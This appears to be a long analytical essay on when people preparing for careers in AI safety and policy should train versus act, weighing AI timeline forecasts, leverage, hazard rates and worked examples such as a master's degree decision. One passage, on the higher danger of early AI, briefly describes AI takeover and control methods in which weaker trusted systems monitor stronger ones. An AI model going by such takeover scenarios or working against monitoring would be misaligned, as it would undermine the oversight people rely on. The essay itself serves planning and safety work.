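The choice of deadline can change the odds of being ready in time as much as the choice of forecaster. On Ord's forecast, a ten-year plan has a 59% chance of finishing before transformative AI. If the point of no return came two years before transformative AI, the chance of finishing in time would fall to 50%. If people could still influence the outcome for five years after transformative AI arrived, it would rise to 80%. Halstead's figure would rise from under 20% to 32% if people still had influence for five years after his own milestone.

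The date also depends on the job. AI may overtake a safety researcher's skills well before it weakens a regulator's legal authority. The graduate's plan therefore has a later deadline than a ten-year plan to become a leading technical researcher, although her route to a senior post is probably less certain.

### If AI development slows down

Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible. A deliberate slowdown would give people more time to prepare, and has become easier to imagine. ETV Bharat reported that on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

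Suppose companies agreed to this and it gave people an extra year or two. If every date in Ord's forecast were two years later, a ten-year plan would have a 67% chance of finishing in time instead of 59%. On Halstead's forecast, the chance for a five-year plan would rise from 32% to 40%. If a superhuman researcher arrived in 2029 instead of 2027, the graduate would still only be in her third year. A short slowdown helps people who are nearly ready the most, such as an official who expects a promotion in 2028.

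"AI 2040: Plan A", which Kokotajlo's team published as a proposal rather than a prediction, aims for a much longer slowdown. In an 80,000 Hours Podcast episode summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo described a deal between the United States and China to ban a runaway acceleration of AI research, with inspections so each side could check what the other was doing. AI would reach the level of top human experts by the mid-2030s. The countries would pause at that level while researchers worked out how to make more powerful systems safe, and superintelligence would arrive in 2040.

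The graduate would complete her ten years at the end of 2036, about three years before superintelligence. But by 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans would still have jobs. AI could do the technical analysis better and more cheaply than she could, so most of her remaining value would come from her authority and other people's trust in her. There might be plenty of use for both, since Kokotajlo expects hundreds of officials on each side to be in constant contact, much as American and Soviet staff were during the Second World War.

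But she would probably be ready too late to help bring the deal about. In the scenario, a president has to decide in 2028 or 2029 whether to pursue it, and by then she would have two or three years' experience. Her long plan would depend on people who were already in a position to act.

The Plan A team puts the chance of this deal or something like it at 5 to 20%. If the deal guaranteed that she was ready in time, and her chance without it was 20%, the highest consistent with Halstead's forecast, her overall chance would be between 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 24% and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%. That is an improvement, but she would still be more likely than not to be late.

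### What a shorter horizon does to training

Economists have a general explanation for why people should train less when they have less time to use what they learn. In a 1967 model, Yoram Ben-Porath treated learning as an investment, in which a person gives up some earnings now for higher earnings in every remaining year of work. The benefit ends when she stops working, so the same course is worth more at 25 than at 55, and people do most of their learning early in life.

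This is called the horizon effect. If a year of training takes away one year of output and then adds a fraction r to output in each of the next T years, it is worth taking when r × T is greater than 1, ignoring interest. For someone with 40 working years ahead, training is worth taking if it makes her more than 2.5% more productive. With ten years left, it has to add more than 10%, and with five years, more than the 20% in Todd's example. As the horizon shortens, training with small benefits is the first to stop being worthwhile. A year of training that doubles a person's output would still be worthwhile if she had only two years to use it.

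The model was built to explain earnings, and it fits influence over AI less well. It treats all remaining years alike, but the graduate may be able to help far more in some years than in others. She also doesn't know T. She can use the average number of years she expects to have, as in the earlier example with three possible dates, but she should count a scenario in which AI arrives during her training as zero years rather than leave it out.

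People seem to respond to a shorter time horizon. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (2013), by Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey, studies families with Huntington's, an inherited brain disease that usually appears in middle age and greatly shortens life. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation. The study compares people who started with the same risk but then learned, from a genetic test or early symptoms, whether they carried it.

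People who learned that they would probably die young completed less education and less job training. The researchers estimated that a 10% shorter life expectancy reduces college attendance by about 4% (an elasticity of 0.40). They calculated that differences in life expectancy could explain about 10% of the variation in college enrolment between countries.

The study is evidence of what people do when they expect to have less time, but it doesn't establish what they should do. Some carriers may have left education because they were distressed or already ill, or because they preferred to spend the time with their families. They also had far better information than the graduate has. A genetic test for Huntington's is highly reliable and its result doesn't change, while the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a superhuman researcher forward by a year or more between August and November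 2026. If she gives up a degree because of one forecast and the next gives a date ten years later, she may find it hard to go back.

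## Whether work counts for more if AI arrives soon

Besides a forecast, the graduate needs to estimate how much good her work would do in each scenario, because it might do more if AI arrives early than if it arrives late. Suppose she agrees with Ord that transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years. She should still plan mainly for those five years if her work would do more than four times as much good in that scenario as in the slower ones. At exactly four times, the expected good would be equal, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1.

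Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, thinks most people should concentrate on the early dates. In a reply to Ord's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, he agreed that a forecast should cover a wide range of years, but he gave a 25% chance of automated AI R&D within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also argues that work has more leverage if AI arrives soon, because fewer people will have worked on the problem, the work is easier to aim, and the risk is higher.

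### Fewer people on the problem

If AI arrives at the end of 2028, only work that people finish by then can help. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the field has about 1,100 full-time staff, and that field will have done most of the work. If AI arrives at the end of 2036, the field will have had eight more years to recruit, and governments will have had longer to take an interest. One more person is therefore a larger share of the total effort if AI arrives in 2028.

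How much more she achieves there depends on how fast returns diminish. Ord uses the common assumption that returns are logarithmic, so every doubling of the total work done brings the same improvement. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 person-years of research then helps as much as going from 2,000 to 4,000, so an extra year of work is worth half as much once the total has doubled. If the field has always grown at a constant percentage rate and continues to do so, the total work grows at that rate too. The table shows how much more an extra year of work would then be worth if AI arrived at the end of 2028 instead of the end of 2036.

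| Growth of the field per year | Value of an extra year of work, 2028 compared with 2036 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 times |
| 20% | 4.3 times |
| 30% | 8.2 times |
| 40% | 14.8 times |

If the field grows 30% a year, close to its recent rate, early work would be worth about eight times as much as later work. That estimate may be too high, since growth will probably slow as the field gets larger. Some jobs also become more useful when more people work on the problem. For example, an official who wants to make AI companies test their models can do little until researchers have invented good tests.

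The ratio could also be too low, because it leaves out everyone who has yet to join. Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, points out that the world doesn't yet take the prospect of a sudden acceleration in AI very seriously, which gives outsized influence to the people who do. They would lose that advantage if governments put thousands of people on the problem.

A person's growing influence weakens the neglectedness argument. Suppose the field grows by 30% a year and she starts work at the end of 2026. Her influence grows at a constant rate and triples over ten years. By the end of 2028, she has done as much as a beginner would in 2.2 years, or 2.2 beginner-years of work. By the end of 2036, she has done 18 beginner-years, but each is worth only 1/8.2 as much because the field is 8.2 times larger than in 2028, so the total is still worth 2.2. If her influence grew tenfold instead,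 her work would be worth 2.5 beginner-years if AI arrived in 2028 and 4.8 if it arrived in 2036. Someone who expects her influence to much more than triple could therefore do more good if AI arrives later, even in a crowded field.

How neglected a project is also depends on which scenario other people are planning for. If most people in AI safety already work as though AI will arrive by 2028, projects that would produce results in 2036 may be the neglected ones.

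### Knowing what to aim at

Greenblatt argues that work is easier to aim if AI arrives soon, because less will have changed by the time the work has to be useful. Suppose a researcher designs a safety rule that makes sense only if she has correctly guessed which company will lead, which technique it will use and which party will be in government. If each guess has a 95% chance of being right for 2028, there is an 86% chance that all three are right. If each has a 70% chance for 2036, the chance that all three are right is 34%, so the rule is two and a half times as likely to be usable in 2028 as in 2036.

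Greenblatt also expects people to think better about events that will happen soon. Psychologists have found that people tend to think about the distant future in abstract terms and about the near future in practical ones. Someone who has to get a rule through a committee next spring will probably notice obstacles she would miss in a plan for the 2040s.

The argument from aim counts more against some long plans than others. A researcher who studies how to control the AI of 2040 has to guess now what it will be like. The graduate doesn't have to, because she can spend the next few years learning how government works and choose her target later. Her skills and contacts would be useful for dealing with many different companies and techniques, although they would lose value if another country took the lead in AI.

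Very short timelines can also leave too little time for useful work. According to Delaney, some work needs a long time to succeed, either because many steps have to happen in order, as in some international agreements, or because it grows exponentially, as a movement does. If AI arrived within a year, few people outside senior posts in companies and governments could do much about it. Delaney adds that anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to advice on AI safety may expect to achieve more under a later president.

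### Where the danger is greatest

If AI arrives soon, it is probably more dangerous, because it is likely to improve faster once AI research is automated. Forethought's January 2026 note on leverage, by Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill, explains why speed matters. The most promising ways to prevent an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, use trusted, weaker AI systems to train and monitor stronger ones. These methods work less well if the stronger systems become far more capable than the weaker ones within months. Officials would also have less time to react.

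Taylor and MacAskill accept that early AI is probably riskier overall, but give one reason to doubt it. Companies train today's models on human writing, so the models learn a lot about human values, which makes it relatively easy to train them to act on those values. If AI takes another 20 years, it may come from a method without this advantage, such as training systems from scratch to win at strategy games.

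Even if the risk is higher, a person can't necessarily reduce it by more. In one simple model, the chance of avoiding a takeover, p, is an S-shaped function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x rises with the amount of safety work people do. A small amount of extra work then raises p in proportion to p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is one half.

| Risk of takeover | Effect of extra work, compared with its effect at 50% risk |
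|---|---|
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 95% | 19% |

If the risk is 50% when AI arrives early and 10% when it arrives late, the same work does 2.8 times as much good in the early scenario. But if the risk is 95% early and 50% late, it does about a fifth as much. Someone who is very pessimistic therefore has reason to plan for late scenarios, where people still have a reasonable chance of success. Card players call this "playing to your outs", which means assuming you will draw the card you need because you lose otherwise. Greenblatt acknowledges that his argument from risk depends on how high a person thinks the risk is.

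### Changing plans later

Greenblatt also expects most work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI takes longer, and thinks work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if AI arrives soon. Taylor and MacAskill agree in part, but point out that some plans for slow scenarios have to start now. For example, a person who spends five years on urgent projects can't then build a movement in six months.

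Believing that AI will arrive soon can also lead people to do harm. If the staff of an AI company are convinced that a careless rival will soon build dangerous AI, they may try to build it first and so make it arrive sooner. The graduate is unlikely to have that effect in a junior safety job, but she could if she joined a company to speed up its research.

Delaney weighs most of these considerations and finds the case for prioritizing short timelines a bit stronger. He suggests focusing on the 30th percentile of a forecast, the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That date is early 2034 on the straight-line version of Ord's forecast, about four and a half years before his median, and around spring 2029 on Greenblatt's forecast for automated AI R&D. The choice of forecast and milestone therefore moves the date about as much as Delaney's adjustment does.

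### What eight more years would bring

Taylor and MacAskill's main objection is that people often count the advantages of short timelines and forget what they could do with more time. They compare three scenarios, in which automated AI R&D arrives by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

With more time, resources can grow as researchers train others and use early findings to choose what to study next, and as organisations raise money. Taylor and MacAskill put the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25% a year. The Forum version of their note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, bases this range on Todd's estimate that the number of people grew by 10 to 20% a year between 2015 and 2020, and on growth in committed donations of 24% a year between 2015 and 2021, excluding FTX funds. If growth continued at 10 to 25% a year, the community would have two to six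 times its present resources after eight years.

Understanding of the dangers would also improve. Researchers have only in the last few years published detailed analyses of some important dangers, such as a small group using AI to stage a coup. In a slower scenario, people might also have a long period in which to hire human-level AI systems for safety research. An organisation with enough money could then employ thousands of equally good researchers at once, without recruiting or training them.

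This objection is stronger for the community than for one person. A field with six times as many people can reduce the risk by more in total, but under the logarithmic assumption an extra person reduces it by only a sixth as much. Someone who runs a foundation or builds a movement should care about the total, while the graduate should care mainly about what she adds, unless her work makes the field grow.

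### How good a future the work would save

Taylor and MacAskill also argue that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future without one would be better. They multiply how much a person reduces the chance of takeover by the value of the future without one. Someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in either 2027 or 2035 should prefer whichever year would lead to the better future.

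To compare the years, each of them estimated the chance of avoiding four ways the future could go badly wrong. For each estimate, they assumed that people had avoided a takeover and succeeded at everything higher in the table.

| Chance of success | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
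| No other catastrophe, such as a major war or engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough power goes to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| Those people reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| All four (value of the future) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

The future is worth 1.29 times as much if automated AI R&D arrives in 2035 as if it arrives in 2027 on Taylor's figures, and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. So someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should plan for 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill) in the 2027 scenario.

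Taylor and MacAskill rate 2045 below 2035, mainly because they think China would be more likely to lead by then and power would be more likely to end up with very few people. The future is worth 1.93 times as much in 2035 as in 2045 by Taylor's figures, and 1.58 times as much by MacAskill's. Taylor's ratio seems slightly too high, because her four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 given in the note. The correct product would lower her ratio to about 1.75.

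These numbers are too uncertain to rely on heavily. Nearly all of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the two rows about values and reflection. Without them, the ratios would be only 1.04 and 1.06. Taylor describes her estimates in both rows as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection. They initially expected the future to be best if AI took a long time. After doing the exercise, they concluded that a slightly different model, or the same model on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They consider the figures less important than the general point that the value of the future matters as well as the reduction in risk.

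### Different dates for different work

Their conclusion depends on what a person has to offer. They think researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start immediately should plan for the short scenario if they want to prevent a takeover. These people could plausibly reduce the risk by 30 to 50% more in that scenario, which would make up for the lower value of the future.

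Funders should plan for AI to arrive closer to 2035. If it arrives in 2027, the field will probably be short of skilled people and have more money than it can use. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well when new organisations have no time to hire and train staff. With eight more years, funders could increase their spending gradually and perhaps pay for AI researchers too.

Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend that people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups or helping society reason better, plan for about 2045. This work is valuable only if people avoid an AI takeover, so its expected value is the size of the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding one. If that chance were 60% in the short scenario and 80% in the long one, the same improvement would be worth a third more in the long one.

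They are unsure whether people could achieve as large an improvement by then. Many people in AI safety now work at the leading AI companies or know people who do, and they may lose the influence this gives them if governments or Chinese companies take over. Greenblatt finds this the most appealing argument against his own view, but he isn't convinced that a large share of the work should aim at such improvements, or that such improvements have more leverage if AI arrives late.

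The graduate doesn't fit easily into any of these groups. She can start work now, but she doesn't yet know the field well enough to do the work Taylor and MacAskill have in mind for the short scenario. If she expects to become good at reducing takeover risk only in the early 2030s, their estimates make the 2035 scenario more attractive.

### A master's degree as a test case

tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, applies the idea of leverage to a specific career decision. The post appeared on Multiplier, a blog of Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy. A person is deciding whether to take a two-year master's degree in public policy, from January 2027 to December 2028, or go straight into an entry-level policy job. The degree would make her 40% more effective in every year from 2029 to 2036 and would make no difference after that.

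Someone who treats the arrival of transformative AI at the end of 2033 as a deadline could work for seven years without a two-year degree or five years with it. If the degree makes each year of work 1.4 times as valuable, the two options are equal, because 5 × 1.4 = 7. When tlevin replaces the single deadline with a range of possible dates, the degree comes out slightly ahead.

But important decisions come both before and after AI arrives, so tlevin suggests planning around decision importance, the share of consequential decisions about AI that falls in each period. In conversation, Greenblatt endorsed shares of roughly 15% before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036, and 40% later. These dates are noticeably later than his forecasts for AI capabilities.

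Without the degree, the person works through all three periods up to 2036 and scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. With it, she misses the first period but is 40% more effective in the next two, so she scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, slightly more than without it. tlevin leaves out the period after 2036 because the person does the same work then either way.

tlevin then multiplies each share by a weight for leverage, so that work before 2029 counts three times as much as work from 2029 to 2036, and work after 2036 counts a third as much. Dividing by the total gives the share of decision importance adjusted for leverage.

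| Period | Decision importance | Weight | Importance × weight | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

With the adjusted shares, going straight to work scores 44 + 24 + 19 = 87, while the degree now scores only 1.4 × (24 + 19), or about 60. tlevin, who is on a four-year break from a master's, probably won't go back to it.

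### How much depends on the weight of three

The weight given to early work rests on little evidence. It comes from a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, whose median answers tlevin adapted to a slightly different question. "Quite possibly these are totally wrong," tlevin writes of the weights, while finding the arguments for higher ratios about as good as those for lower ones.

The result would hold even if tlevin's weight of three for early work were almost two and a half times too high. If early work has a weight of w and the other weights stay the same, going straight to work scores 15w + 45 and the degree scores 63. The scores are equal when w = 1.2, so going straight to work scores higher if work before 2029 is worth more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years.

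A more useful course would still be worth taking at a higher weight. With these figures, the options are equal when the weight is three times the fractional gain in effectiveness.

| Gain in effectiveness from two years of study | Early weight above which she should go straight to work |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 |
| 40% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 3 |
| 200% | 6 |

A course that makes her only 20% more effective is worse than starting work now, even if early work counts no more than later work. At tlevin's weight for early work, a course that doubles her effectiveness breaks even, and one that triples it is clearly worth taking. Few master's degrees make anyone twice as effective, but one might if an employer requires it for posts with real authority.

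Taylor and MacAskill's estimates allow a rough check. Suppose the weight of three measures only how much more a person can reduce the risk of takeover, and the future is worth 1.29 or 1.54 times as much if AI arrives later. Dividing by those figures lowers the weight to 2.3 or 1.9, and the degree is still the worse choice. If the original weight were only 1.5, the same correction would lower it to 1.16 or 0.97, and the degree would be the better choice.

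The weight may also be too high because tlevin's calculation applies it to all decisions before 2029, including those in worlds where AI arrives in 2040, while Greenblatt's arguments apply to worlds in which AI arrives soon. If a third of the importance before 2029 belonged to slower scenarios and had a weight of 1, the average weight would be 2.3. Some of the 15% may also fall before the course starts. If 3 of the 15 percentage points did, the degree would be the worse choice only if the weight were above 1.5.

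### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation counts work only in the period when a person does it, which undervalues early work. A good safety test from 2027 could still be in use in 2035, and a new government unit could shape decisions for decades. The calculation also assumes that she learns nothing useful in two years on the job. Even without the leverage weights, the degree scores only 3 points higher, and the two later periods are worth 45. Working first would therefore score higher if those two years raised what she achieved from 2029 to 2036 by more than about 7% (3 ÷ 45), through lasting results or experience.

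But AI could make some of that early work redundant. In another Forum comment, Ord considers research that people won't need until late in AI's development. If there is a 50% chance that AI systems will do more than 100 times as much work on the question before then, research on it today loses about half its value. If the chance is 90%, it loses about nine-tenths, though he thinks it is hard to be that confident. With a 50% chance, a safety researcher's early results would have to add about 13% to what she achieved later, instead of 7%, to make up for skipping the degree.

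Assuming that the degree has no effect after 2036 understates its value, because 40% of decision importance falls in that period. If the 40% gain were permanent, the degree would win by 119 (1.4 × 85) to 100 on the unadjusted figures, but it would still lose by 79 to 100 with the leverage weights.

The years after 2036 matter even more to the graduate considering the government job, because she would become a senior official only at the end of 2036. Those years, when she would have the most influence, contain 40% of decision importance but only 13% of the adjusted total. The low weight for late work reduces that share more than the high weight for early work does. If early work kept its weight of three but late work counted as much as work from 2029 to 2036, the share would be 31%. If early work had no extra weight but late work still counted for a third, the share would be 18%.

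The weight of one third comes from the same survey and suits some goals better than others. It seems reasonable for an official who wants to prevent a takeover, since many more people will probably be working on that by the late 2030s. But an official who wants to help decide how governments share power and wealth after AGI could reasonably give late work a weight above one, because Taylor and MacAskill think this work has the most leverage if AI takes longer to arrive.

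## Working out the best year and the break-even odds

The calculation for the master's degree divided the future into four periods and weighted each one. Applying the same reasoning to single years gives the year in which a person's work would do the most expected good. The reasoning also gives the break-even probability, which is the chance of the short scenario at which preparing and acting now have equal expected impact.

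### The formula

Let t be the number of years from now. The expected impact of a year's work at that point is

I(t) = A(t) × L(t) × S(t)

A(t) is ability, meaning how much the person can achieve in a year compared with today. L(t) is leverage, meaning how much good the same work does at that time compared with today. S(t) is the probability that it is not yet too late to help. Suppose that in five years the graduate is four times as able, the same work does half as much good, and there is a 60% chance that it is not too late to help. A year of her work at that point is worth 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2 times what it is worth now.

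To find the best year, take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum: ln I = ln A + ln L + ln S. Differentiating gives

growth rate of I = growth rate of A − rate at which L falls − hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance per year that the opportunity to help closes, given that it is still open. Expected impact rises as long as ability grows faster than the other two rates combined. It peaks when the growth rate of ability equals their sum, provided ability's growth is slowing.

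Todd told the 80,000 Hours Podcast that the best year is "where those two cross", meaning the rising curve of ability and the falling curve of leverage. This picture is helpful, but ability and leverage have different units, so the crossing point depends on how each is scaled. If both curves start at 1, they cross today. If the graduate measures her ability against a senior official's and starts at 0.1, they cross later, although nothing about her situation has changed. Growth rates can be compared because they all have the same unit, a fraction per year.

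### A worked example

Suppose leverage halves every three years, as it would with logarithmic returns in a field that grows by 26% a year. The continuous rate is then 0.23 (ln 2 ÷ 3). A continuous growth rate of 0.23 compounds to 26% over a year, and 0.46 compounds to 58%.

Suppose also that the hazard rate is 0.10. She then has a 61% chance of still being in time after five years and 37% after ten, which is more pessimistic than Ord's forecast and more optimistic than Halstead's. This rate is also close to what Todd heard in the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2026, when many of the people he considered the best AI forecasters told him there could be a 10% chance of automated AI R&D that year. They expected the chance to be higher in later years, and a rising hazard rate would make the best year earlier.

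Ability must therefore grow faster than 0.23 + 0.10 = 0.33, or 39% a year, for waiting to be worthwhile. If her ability grows steadily tenfold over ten years, the rate is only 0.23. Her expected impact would then fall by about 10% a year from the start, so her best year would be this one. If it grows steadily a hundredfold over ten years, the rate is 0.46, well above the 0.33 needed to justify waiting.

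But steady growth at 0.46 never produces a peak, because each year would be 14% better than the one before and she would always do better to wait. In a real career, the growth rate has to fall to zero at some point, since productivity in most fields seems to peak between the ages of 40 and 50, according to 80,000 Hours.

Suppose instead that her ability grows at 0.60 × e^(−0.12t). The rate starts at 0.60, or 82% a year, and falls to 0.33 after five years and 0.18 after ten.

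| Years from now | Ability | Leverage | Chance of being in time | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 0.63 | 82% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 0.31 | 61% | 1.8 |
| 8 | 22 | 0.16 | 45% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 33 | 0.10 | 37% | 1.2 |
| 15 | 65 | 0.03 | 22% | 0.5 |

Her best year to act is the fifth, even though after ten years she is 33 times as able as she was at the start. In year ten she can achieve more than three times as much as in year five, but her expected impact is a third lower.

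The peak is also fairly flat. Any time from year three to year seven gives at least 92% of the maximum, so it matters little whether she aims for 2030 or 2032, but aiming for 2041 would be a serious mistake on these numbers.

A 33-fold gain is far more than the evidence from legislatures and employers supports. If growth faded in the same way but the gain after ten years were only tenfold, her best time to act would be about 18 months from now. If the gain were less than about sevenfold, her best time would be today.

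An official's influence tends to jump at each promotion rather than grow smoothly, so she can find her best year by comparing the years just after each jump. Suppose she becomes four times as influential after three years and ten times after eight. With the same leverage and hazard, a year of work just after her first promotion is worth 1.5 times a year of work today, and a year just after her second is worth 0.7 times. The middle-ranking post would be the one to plan for, even though the senior one would give her two and a half times as much influence.

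### What moves the date

The result depends heavily on the two rates that count against waiting. This table varies those two rates and keeps the fast but fading growth of ability. A hazard rate of 0.05 roughly matches Ord's forecast, and 0.23 matches Halstead's forecast for the automated coder.

| Hazard rate | Best time if leverage halves every three years | If it halves every six years | If it stays constant |
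|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.3 years | 10.7 years | 20.7 years |
| 0.10 | 5.0 years | 8.5 years | 14.9 years |
| 0.23 | 2.2 years | 4.6 years | 8.0 years |

Leverage matters at least as much here as forecasts, though people mostly argue about forecasts when they discuss career timing. In the worked example, halving the hazard rate delays the best time to act by a little over a year, while halving the rate at which leverage falls delays it by three and a half years.

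Leverage may even rise for some kinds of work. Ord's July 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, described the difficulty of aiming work at a distant danger, which he called nearsightedness. A person could spend a decade on one approach to AI safety and then learn that it was the wrong one, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. If that tenfold rise took 20 years, leverage would grow at 0.115 a year, enough to outweigh a hazard rate of 0.10. A researcher would then gain slightly by waiting even if she learned nothing in the meantime.

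But Ord thought that work that changes a field's direction, improves people's abilities or brings in more people might be worth ten times as much if done early. An hour of movement building, for example, could lead to a hundred hours of other people's work later. This supports building career capital early, since skills and political influence remain useful whichever danger turns out to matter most.

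His advice assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, because the surveys he used gave medians of 2040 and 2050 for human-level AI. Much of that time has passed, and researchers can now test their ideas on systems that may resemble the dangerous ones, so nearsightedness is a much weaker reason to postpone safety research in 2026 than it was in 2014.

Todd argued in March 2023 that leverage falls. In a comment on a post about PhDs by Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, he estimated that a year of work on AI safety was worth 3 to 10 times as much then as it would be ten years later, a rate of 0.11 to 0.23 a year. This was partly because the community was growing, so people who joined early could help it grow for longer. He also pointed out that some research has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people working for one year achieve far less than ten people working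 for ten years.

### The best year and the best career

The graduate can work in more than one year, and she wants the largest total influence over her career. The date of the peak doesn't by itself tell her when to start.

If she would learn as quickly in a direct job as in any other, she should start one at once. In the worked example, the first five years would then provide about half of her expected impact over the decade, and she would lose that half if she spent those years only preparing for the peak.

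At the other extreme, suppose she learns only in full-time training and stops improving as soon as she starts work. She should then stop training when her ability's growth rate falls to 0.33, which again happens after five years. Her expected impact over the rest of her career would be 1.8 times what it would be if she started work today and never improved.

Most jobs fall between these extremes. If direct work builds her ability half as fast as training does, starting at once gives her the equivalent of 6.0 years of today's work over the next ten, while five years of training followed by five of work gives 5.9. If there is still time to help after that, the person who trained is three times as able. Two people who agree about every forecast can therefore still disagree about whether to train first, because they differ on how much a direct job teaches.

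### How long training takes to pay for itself

Many decisions are about a single year, such as whether to take a course. If a year of pure training raises output by a fraction g, it takes 1/g working years to make up for the lost output. In Todd's example, a 20% gain would take five working years, so it falls just short on a five-year horizon that includes the training and leaves only four.

A year of training can break even if the person keeps doing some of her normal work. If she keeps up a fraction w of her normal output while she trains, she loses 1 − w of a year's output and needs (1 − w)/g years to recover it, where g is her productivity gain. With w = 0.2 and a gain of 20%, that is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 years, exactly the time left after the training year. An evening course that reduces her output by a tenth of a year's work and makes her 5% more productive makes up the loss in two years.

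Todd also told The Cognitive Revolution that people can often find changes worth much more than 20%. They might retrain in machine learning, or spend a year moving into policy.

This rule counts every later year equally, but later years are worth less if leverage falls and the opportunity may close. Let r be the rate at which leverage falls plus the rate at which the opportunity closes. The years after the training year are then together worth 1/(e^r − 1) times as much as the training year, so training is worthwhile only if g is greater than e^r − 1. At r = 0.33, those later years are together worth only 2.5 times the training year, and the course has to add more than 39% to be worthwhile.

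| Hazard rate | Gain needed if leverage stays constant | Gain needed if leverage halves every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 32% |
| 0.10 | 11% | 39% |
| 0.23 | 26% | 59% |

These figures are for a gain that lasts and a person who never retires. If her new skill goes out of date, she needs a larger gain.

### Why one estimate is 7% and another is 20%

In 2022, Todd gave a much lower hurdle than the 20% in his podcast example. He was responding to *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (tlevin, 2022), which estimated that a one-year delay reduces the lifetime impact of someone in a policy career by 10 to 20%. The estimate assumed that AI would arrive in about 20 years and that the person would be promoted about four times by then, tripling their impact each time. Four promotions would therefore multiply their impact by 81. If that growth were smooth,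 the last year before AI arrived would account for about 20% of their total impact, and a person who started a year late would lose that year.

Todd objected that this treats 20 years as a certain deadline. If 20 years is only the median, there is a 50% chance that AI arrives later, when the person would be at their most productive. He suggested a constant yearly risk instead. About 3.5% a year gives a 50% chance of AI within 20 years, and 6.5% gives a 50% chance within ten.

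With a 5% yearly risk, and productivity that grows by 30% a year to a peak of 100 times its starting level, he calculated that a year's delay reduces lifetime impact by 6.6%. Delaying a year would therefore be worthwhile for a gain of about 7%. A 40-year career gives the same result. About 5 percentage points of the loss come from the extra year of risk, and the rest from having one less year at the peak before retirement.

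Most of the difference between 7% and 20% comes from the time horizon. A constant risk of 5% a year means AI arrives after 20 years on average. By the simple rule, a person with 20 working years ahead needs a gain of only 1/20, or 5%, while someone with five years ahead needs 20%. The two calculations also measure slightly different things, since in Todd's comment a year's delay pushes back all of the person's later growth.

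tlevin replied that a constant risk could mislead people if the danger was low for a decade and then rose in the 2030s. Todd tried 2% a year for ten years and 7% after that, and the loss rose to about 8%. The shape of the forecast made little difference in that case. A hazard rate several times higher makes a large one, and so does falling leverage, which his calculation left out. If he had included his later estimate that work loses two-thirds to nine-tenths of its value over ten years, a year of training would have had to add roughly 17 to 32%.

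The same omission matters for longer delays. Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, used a Metaculus forecast with a median of July 2027 for AGI. It gave a 9% chance that AGI had already arrived and a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, nearly six years after the forecast. If work after AGI is worthless, then excluding that 9%, a six-year delay leaves 41 ÷ 91 = 45% of a career's value. A PhD would therefore be worthwhile if it made someone slightly more than twice as effective.

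Todd's comment on leverage was a reply to this calculation. With his figures, work done six years later is worth only 25 to 52% as much, even if it is done before AGI, so the PhD would have to make her 4.3 to 8.8 times as effective, not 2.2 times. Lawsen answered that the calculation also leaves out factors that strengthen the case for the PhD. Work after AGI probably has some value, and people close to AGI will have a clearer idea of what it looks like. Senior researchers may also become more useful as a field fills up with juniors who need direction. Todd accepted that work could become more valuable closer to AGI.

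### The odds at which two plans are equal

Sometimes the choice is between two whole plans, and it is easier to compare how each would turn out if AI came early or late. Let p be the probability of the early scenario. Acting now has an advantage if AI comes early, and building career capital has one if AI comes late. The plans are equal when p × (advantage of acting) = (1 − p) × (advantage of investing), which gives

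break-even p = advantage of investing ÷ (advantage of investing + advantage of acting)

If the early scenario is more likely than this, acting now is better.

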